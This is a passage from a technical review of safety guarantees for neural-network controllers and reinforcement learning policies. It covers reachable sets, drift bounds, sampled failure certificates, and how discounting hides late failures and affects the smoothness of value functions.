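Long horizons remain a problem for this method too. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times when the horizon was extended fivefold. These ratios exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting along the three tilt angles lowered the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. An older interval method that Shen and Chou used as a baseline for quadrotor dynamics returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases.

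None of these experiments includes a Lipschitz bound for comparison, but one can be calculated from the equations of another quadrotor model. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a network with layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons to fly the quadrotor past two obstacles in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The starting positions fill a cube with sides of 1, and each velocity component starts between −0.5 and 0.5. The computed boxes avoid both obstacles, whose radii are 0.5 and 0.3.

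In straight-line distance, the dynamics alone have an L_x of at least 1.22, because velocity differences add to position differences at every step. The composed constant can't be smaller, whatever the policy. Over 20 steps it multiplies the initial gap by more than 50, so it allows a trajectory from a corner of the starting set to end about 65 units from one that started in the middle, even though the goal is only about four units away. This bound is too loose to be useful here, whereas the boxes prove that the flight is safe.

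A reachable set can also give a guarantee with no time limit. If the computed set for one step lies entirely inside the set for the step before, the state can never leave that earlier set. Like the ceiling bε/(1 − L) for a contraction, this bound holds at every later step, but it doesn't require the loop to contract everywhere. Chaudhury and colleagues found such a set for their unicycle at step 22. It measures 5.5 by 1.0 in position, while the goal region is 1 by 1, so the vehicle provably stays near the goal but not necessarily in it.

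### A safe controller and its neural approximation

Grönwall's inequality and reachable sets can also be used together. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) studies controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every moment to find the smallest correction that keeps the state in a safe region. Such a controller can leave the system safe but stuck at the edge of an obstacle, so it is useful to predict where the system will end up.

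Their method trains a network to imitate the correction, computes reachable boxes for the loop with the network, and then widens the boxes to cover the original controller. The extra width comes from a bound on the distance δ(t) between the two trajectories. In the notation of the continuous drift bound, it is

δ(t) ≤ bε ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ c(τ) dτ) ds,

where ε is the network's largest error over the region. The rate c(τ) is a one-sided Lipschitz constant, so it can be negative. It can also change with time, because the method recomputes it from the linear bounds on the network over each box. If c is constant, this is the continuous drift bound with c in place of Λ.

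In one test, a point moves in a plane towards the origin and must avoid a round obstacle. The network's largest error was 0.19. The method took about 2.2 seconds to compute 10 seconds of motion from 12 starting boxes, and it showed for each box whether the system reaches the origin or gets stuck at the obstacle.

The bound depends strongly on the sign of the rate. Far from the obstacle, where no correction is needed, the two coordinates shrink at rates of 1 and 5, so the one-sided constant is −1 in the maximum norm. If the network's slope there is negligible, the extra width never exceeds 0.19. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is 5, and Grönwall's bound then gives an extra width of about 2 × 10^20 after 10 seconds.

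The theorem as stated has a gap, however, because its proof writes the network's output as a linear function of the state plus an offset that depends only on time. The offset also depends on the state, so it can differ between the two trajectories. For example, suppose dx/dt = −x + u and the network outputs u = max(0, x). Over states from −1 to 1, linear bounds with slope 0.5 suggest that the distance between trajectories shrinks at a rate of 0.5. But while both states are positive, the network's output cancels the −x term and the distance doesn't shrink.

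Adding the distance between the network's upper and lower linear bounds to ε would make the inequality hold, as long as those bounds also cover the states that the original controller reaches. The extra width would then be larger.

The figure of 0.19 also comes from a grid of 99,472 training points, while the theorem needs the largest error over the whole region.

### Certificates from whole episodes

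Another way to get a guarantee for a whole episode is to run many episodes and count the failures. This requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the network's weights, and the number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the network's size. Because the test runs the real closed loop, it includes any drift and feedback correction.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from four training methods on three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. An episode fails if the robot does not complete the task or its total safety cost exceeds 100. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the number of failures to compute an upper limit on the true failure probability. This limit is the highest probability at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. A policy passes if the limit is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all the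 noise settings tested together.

Without noise, only two of the twelve combinations of policy and task passed. The best policy for a four-legged robot failed in 0.81% of episodes, which gave an upper limit of 1.04%. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes but did not pass, because its upper limit was 5.1%.

In the noise tests, action and observation errors can affect the same loop very differently. In a task where a robot drives to a goal, the best policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. Random action noise with an intensity of 0.1, scaled to the range of each action, raised the failure rate only to 3.0%. Adding observation noise of the same intensity raised it to 68%. For one of the car policies, observation noise of 0.05 alone raised failures from 20% to 75%, while action noise of 0.1 had almost no effect.

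A steep policy that turns small observation errors into large action errors would explain the difference, but the experiment did not measure action deviations.

The certificate applies only under the conditions tested. The errors must come from the same distribution, so testing with random noise gives no assurance about errors that always push in the same direction. GS and colleagues also ran a bounded attack on observations and actions, but passing that test does not rule out a stronger attack within the same limits. All the episodes ran in a simulator, and the guarantee does not cover differences between the simulator and the real robot.

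Sampling also can't establish that failures are impossible. If a policy completes all 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.045%, or one failure in 2,200 episodes. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 4.5 million episodes without a failure. The lower limits on average reward are much weaker. One policy averaged 26, but its lower limit was −274 because the method allows for a very wide range of possible rewards.

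The certified quantity is also an average over starting states. A policy that always fails from a particular 2% of them would pass the 5% test, and a robot that regularly starts in those states would fail each time it did. A reachable set computed for those states would have to include the failures.

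## How discounting hides growth over a finite horizon

An average over time can also hide failures if they always come late. Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which the reward at step t has weight γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so the weights shrink towards zero. Drift that grows exponentially does most of its damage at late steps, where the weights are smallest.

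### The discounted sum of the drift bound

The drift bound at step t is bε(L^t − 1)/(L − 1). Multiplying it by γ^t and adding over all steps gives two geometric series, one in γL and one in γ:

Σ γ^t e_t ≤ bε/(L − 1) · [1/(1 − γL) − 1/(1 − γ)] = bεγ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

The series in γ always converges, so the discounted bound is finite exactly when the series in γL also converges, that is, when L < 1/γ. (The last expression also holds at L = 1.) In continuous time, with weight e^{−ρt}, the same calculation gives bε/(ρ(ρ − Λ)), which is finite when the discount rate ρ exceeds Λ.

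With γ = 0.9 and L = 1.1, the discounted sum is 900bε, but the drift at step 100 can reach about 138,000bε. The discount weight at step 100 is only 0.000027, so that step adds less than 4bε to the sum. The largest contribution, about 7bε, comes from step 25, where the drift bound is 98bε.

The next table keeps γ = 0.9 and gives each quantity as a multiple of bε.

| L | Discounted sum | Drift bound at step 100 | Drift bound at step 500 |
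|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.05 | 164 | 2,610 | 7.9 × 10^11 |
| 1.1 | 900 | 137,796 | 5.0 × 10^21 |
| 1.12 | infinite | 696,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

When L is at least 1 but less than 1/γ (about 1.11 here), the discounted sum is finite even though the drift bound grows without limit. Raising L from 1 to 1.05 less than doubles the discounted sum but multiplies the drift bound at step 500 by more than a billion.

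### From drift to lost value

If the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most K per unit of distance, action errors can lower the discounted value by at most

Kbεγ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

In Theorem 2, Asadi and colleagues derive the same expression for learned models of a system with a single action, with Δ in place of bε and K̄ in place of L. To prove it, they weight their multi-step bound by γ^n and sum over n.

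The theorem requires K̄ to be below 1/2, which would exclude even the running example, whose constant is exactly 0.5, but the sum doesn't need this restriction. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem for every K̄ below 1/γ, the condition for the geometric series to converge. Theorem 3 of the original paper, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the value function, also requires only that γ times the transition constant be below 1.

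The linear example that Asadi and colleagues use for their multi-step bound also attains the value bound if the reward is linear. Starting from zero, the true system collects no reward, and the value predicted by the model equals the bound.

The condition on γL often uses the composed constant. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the value function is Lipschitz if γ(L_x + b·L_π) is below 1, in the notation used here. In the running example, the composed constant is 1.9, so γ would have to be below 0.53, and a reward two steps ahead would count for less than 28% of an immediate one. With the true L of 0.5, any discount factor meets the condition.

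### Unbounded and bounded rewards

Some rewards, such as the negative distance to a target, have no lower limit. For these, the condition L < 1/γ is restrictive. A discount factor of 0.99 requires L below about 1.01, and 0.999 requires L below about 1.001. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1.1, the weighted drift bound eventually grows by 8.9% per step and its sum diverges. If the actual drift grows as the bound does, the discounted objective will reflect it.

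Most tasks bound the reward at each step, so the lost value is finite for every L. If the rewards at any step differ by at most R, everything from step H onwards changes the value by at most Rγ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 at step 500 lowers the value by about 0.66, as does losing a reward of 1 at every step from 500 onwards.

With bounded rewards, discounting can hide drift however fast it grows, provided that it becomes harmful only late. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until its drift exceeds a margin of 1, and nothing afterwards. The table shows the reward it loses when L = 1.1 and the drift equals the bound.

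| bε | First step beyond the margin | Loss with γ = 0.9 | Loss with γ = 0.99 | Loss over 1,000 undiscounted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 6.5% | 77% | 97.4% |
| 0.0001 | 73 | 0.05% | 48% | 92.7% |
| 0.000001 | 121 | 0.0003% | 30% | 87.9% |

With γ = 0.9, the controller in the last row looks almost perfect, even though it fails an eighth of the way through the episode. Raising γ to 0.99 makes these failures visible but still hides slower growth. For example, with L = 1.01 and bε = 0.0001, the drift passes the margin at step 464. The controller then loses only 0.9% of the discounted reward, but 54% of the undiscounted reward for a 1,000-step episode.

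The simulation lemma, a well-known bound for bounded rewards, contains no Lipschitz constant. As Luo and colleagues state it, the lemma limits the error in value to γηR_max/(2(1 − γ)²), where R_max is the largest reward and η is the largest total difference between the true and learned probabilities of the next state. η ignores the distance between states, so the lemma doesn't show that growth is harmless. If two deterministic systems move to different next states, η has its maximum value of 2, however close those states are. For γ of at least 1/2, the lemma then gives no better limit than R_max/(1 − γ), the most that any two values can differ when rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The lemma helps only when the transitions are random and their distributions overlap.

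### Constraints on the worst step

A safety constraint, such as keeping a robot arm away from a person, has to hold at every step. If the discounted sum of drift is S, the drift at step t can be as large as S/γ^t. For γ = 0.9 and t = 100, this is about 38,000 times S. A small positive discounted sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the drift is small at every step of a long episode.

Safe reinforcement learning usually assigns a cost to unsafe states or actions and limits the expected total. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy such a constraint on discounted costs while individual trajectories still enter unsafe states. Removing the discount does not fully solve this. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet an undiscounted budget on average while still taking isolated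 unsafe actions.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens a guarantee. They want the probability of any unsafe state between steps 0 and T to be at most δ. Their cost is 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero achieves the target. With discounting, the same constraint guarantees only a failure probability of at most κδ, where

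κ = (1 + γ^{−1} + γ^{−2} + … + γ^{−T})/(T + 1).

For γ = 0.99 and T = 500, κ is about 30, so a 1% target guarantees only 30%. For T = 1,000, κ is about 2,300, so the same target guarantees nothing.

A better proof could not remove this factor, because a policy that is safe until step 500 and then fails in 30% of episodes still satisfies the discounted constraint for a 1% target. Growing drift tends to cause such late failures, since the state leaves its safe margin only after many steps.

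Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless found that setting γ below 1, together with a smoother cost, worked better in training. They trained a humanoid robot in episodes of 500 steps, and its policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

A discounted sum can certify safety in one case, when its expected value must be exactly zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires of the discounted cost. If costs are never negative, this implies that the policy enters unsafe states with probability zero, because every step has a positive weight. The argument fails for any positive threshold if the horizon is long enough. The zero-cost condition is also hard to check numerically, because with γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds only 1.3 × 10^−23 to the sum.

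Another approach keeps the discount but replaces the sum with a maximum. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) uses a function c that measures constraint violation and takes the largest value of e^{−γt}c(x(t)) over time, where γ is now a continuous discount rate. If c is positive only in unsafe states, a late violation makes this maximum small but still positive, so its sign shows whether a violation occurred.

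*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on the sign of the value. For a deterministic system and policy with discount factor β, it assigns β^N to a run that safely reaches its target after N steps and 0 to a run that doesn't. With β = 0.99, success after 500 steps has a value of 0.0066. In theory, any positive value means success, but an error of 0.01 in a learned value could hide the difference.

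Learned reachability values have this problem. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that a small discount factor can make the learned set of safe starting states too small, because late successes have values near zero. A large discount factor can make the value function discontinuous and destabilise learning. In the paper's drone racing and highway experiments, 0.95 was a good compromise.

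### Discounting as a chance of termination

One defence of discounting is that it describes runs that may end at any time. If each run continues after every step with probability γ, it reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps and only 0.66% of runs reach step 500, so a penalty of 100 at that step averages 0.66 over all runs.

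*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this identity and warns that it may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. The defence therefore fits when something outside the control loop ends the run at a constant rate, for example when a dispatcher may reassign a robot at any moment. It does not fit an episode that always lasts 500 steps, or a robot whose run ends when it falls, because drift makes a fall more likely.

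Some methods let the discount depend on behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) bases it on accumulated cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies γ by a continuation probability that falls when the agent violates a limit. The paper distinguishes its constraint, which averages survival over a random horizon, from a requirement that every step be safe.

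The defence also assumes that the termination rate is known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant rate can lead to hyperbolic discounting, which weights time t by 1/(1 + t/β)^α for positive constants α and β. This weight decays much more slowly than γ^t, and any exponential growth eventually outpaces its decay, so with unbounded rewards the discounted drift bound is infinite for every L above 1.

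Even when termination is random, the discounted total is an average over runs, so a robot that runs for 500 steps still has the full drift at step 500.

### Where the discounted objective stops being smooth

When the gap between trajectories grows fast enough relative to the discount, a tiny change in a policy can cause a disproportionate change in its discounted value. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) locate the threshold using the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which a tiny gap grows, roughly as e^{λt}. They assume the state stays in a bounded region.

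If λ is below −ln γ, a small change in the starting state changes the value at most in proportion. This is the condition γL < 1 with e^λ in place of L. If λ is above −ln γ, the theory guarantees only that a change of size δ alters the value by at most a constant times δ^p, where

p = −ln γ/λ.

This property is called Hölder continuity. Because p is below 1, the slope can be infinite. The same exponent applies to changes in the policy's parameters, so there may be no gradient for a training algorithm to follow.

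One of the paper's examples is close to the running example without control. The state is multiplied by θ at each step but can't leave the interval from −1 to 1, and the cost is its distance from zero. With θ = 1.2, a state that starts at zero has no cost, but one that starts a millionth away reaches the limit after 76 steps and stays there. Its total discounted cost is at least 46 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, but the same lower bound is only about 0.003 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. Both discount factors are past the threshold, but the exponent p is 0.055 for γ = 0.99 and 0.58 for γ = 0.9.

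Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, derive the same kind of result from L. They let the gap between two trajectories grow by a factor of L per step until it reaches the diameter of the state space, then hold it there. For a Lipschitz reward, the value function is Lipschitz if L is below 1/γ and Hölder continuous with exponent ln(1/γ)/ln L if L is above 1/γ. In continuous time, they construct a system that attains their bound when the reward is linear.

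This exponent also explains the slow improvement in the bounded-reward table. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1.1, the exponent is about 0.105, so making the action error 10,000 times smaller reduces the loss by only a factor of about 2.6. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) uses Hölder continuity for a related purpose, extending guarantees for imitators to value functions that aren't Lipschitz.

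Past the threshold, the objective can become rough, but it doesn't have to. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a smooth objective whatever the dynamics. Random noise can restore smoothness. Harder and Peitz prove that adding Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on simulated systems with randomly chosen neural policies, changing the parameters in very small steps. For an inverted pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the objective was nearly a straight line at this scale. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the objective became rougher as γ increased and looked completely jagged at γ = 0.99. They estimated that the acrobot objective's Hölder exponent was about 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a hopping robot, the objective was nearly straight at γ =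 0.8, somewhat rough at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99.

These plots support the theory but can't prove that a gradient is missing. Each value is a sum of 1,000 terms, and Wang and colleagues note that a finite-horizon objective is smooth when the dynamics are differentiable, though it can still be extremely steep. In the running example without control, a change in the starting state grows about 9,100-fold in 50 steps. The policies were also untrained, and training might lead to more stable loops.

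### Discounted training and undiscounted scores

Researchers often train with one objective and report another. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes this practice for Atari games, where agents learn from discounted rewards but their published scores are undiscounted totals over episodes of limited length. The paper recommends reporting the training and evaluation discount factors separately, and using the same evaluation factor for every algorithm compared.

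*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally more stable with γ below 1, even when the real objective has no discount. The smoothness results suggest this may be because a lower γ makes the objective less sensitive to exponentially growing gaps. That lower sensitivity also makes late failures harder to detect from the objective.

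*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) conjectures that performance tends to drop when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is shorter than the episode. Experiments with language-model agents are consistent with this. *ProCredit* (2026) found that training with γ = 0.95 made agents use fewer turns and lowered their accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. Each extra turn before a reward reduces the credit earlier turns receive for it by 5%. These agents lose accuracy because discounting favours short solutions. This mechanism differs from state drift, but in both cases the objective gives too little weight to what happens late.

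Discounting doesn't always lower undiscounted performance. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the reasoning of language models. Its method searches for the lowest γ that preserves undiscounted training accuracy. A similar search could work for a robot controller if the test covered the full episode and recorded the worst step as well as the total reward.

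If every episode has the same length and the only reward comes at the end, discounting doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, γ^H. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves this for a final reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. When success or failure can end an episode early, the discounted objective also favours earlier success, even over a somewhat higher probability of success. Adding rewards at earlier steps to a fixed-length task would also break the equivalence, because discounting shrinks those rewards less than the final one.

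In practice, training algorithms may give more weight to late failures than the discounted objective does. Mestres and colleagues list omitting the discount weighting of the policy gradient among the standard techniques they use. States at step 450 then influence training as much as states at step 0, although the algorithm still discounts the rewards that follow each state. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 500 counts for 0.7% of its size when discounted to step 0, but 61% when discounted to step 450.

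*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) bounds the difference between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions and shows that this difference vanishes as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, applying the discount weights can change the policy an algorithm learns. Omitting them lets the algorithm learn from a late failure, but this helps only if the policy can still correct the drift at states where the penalty has a noticeable weight.
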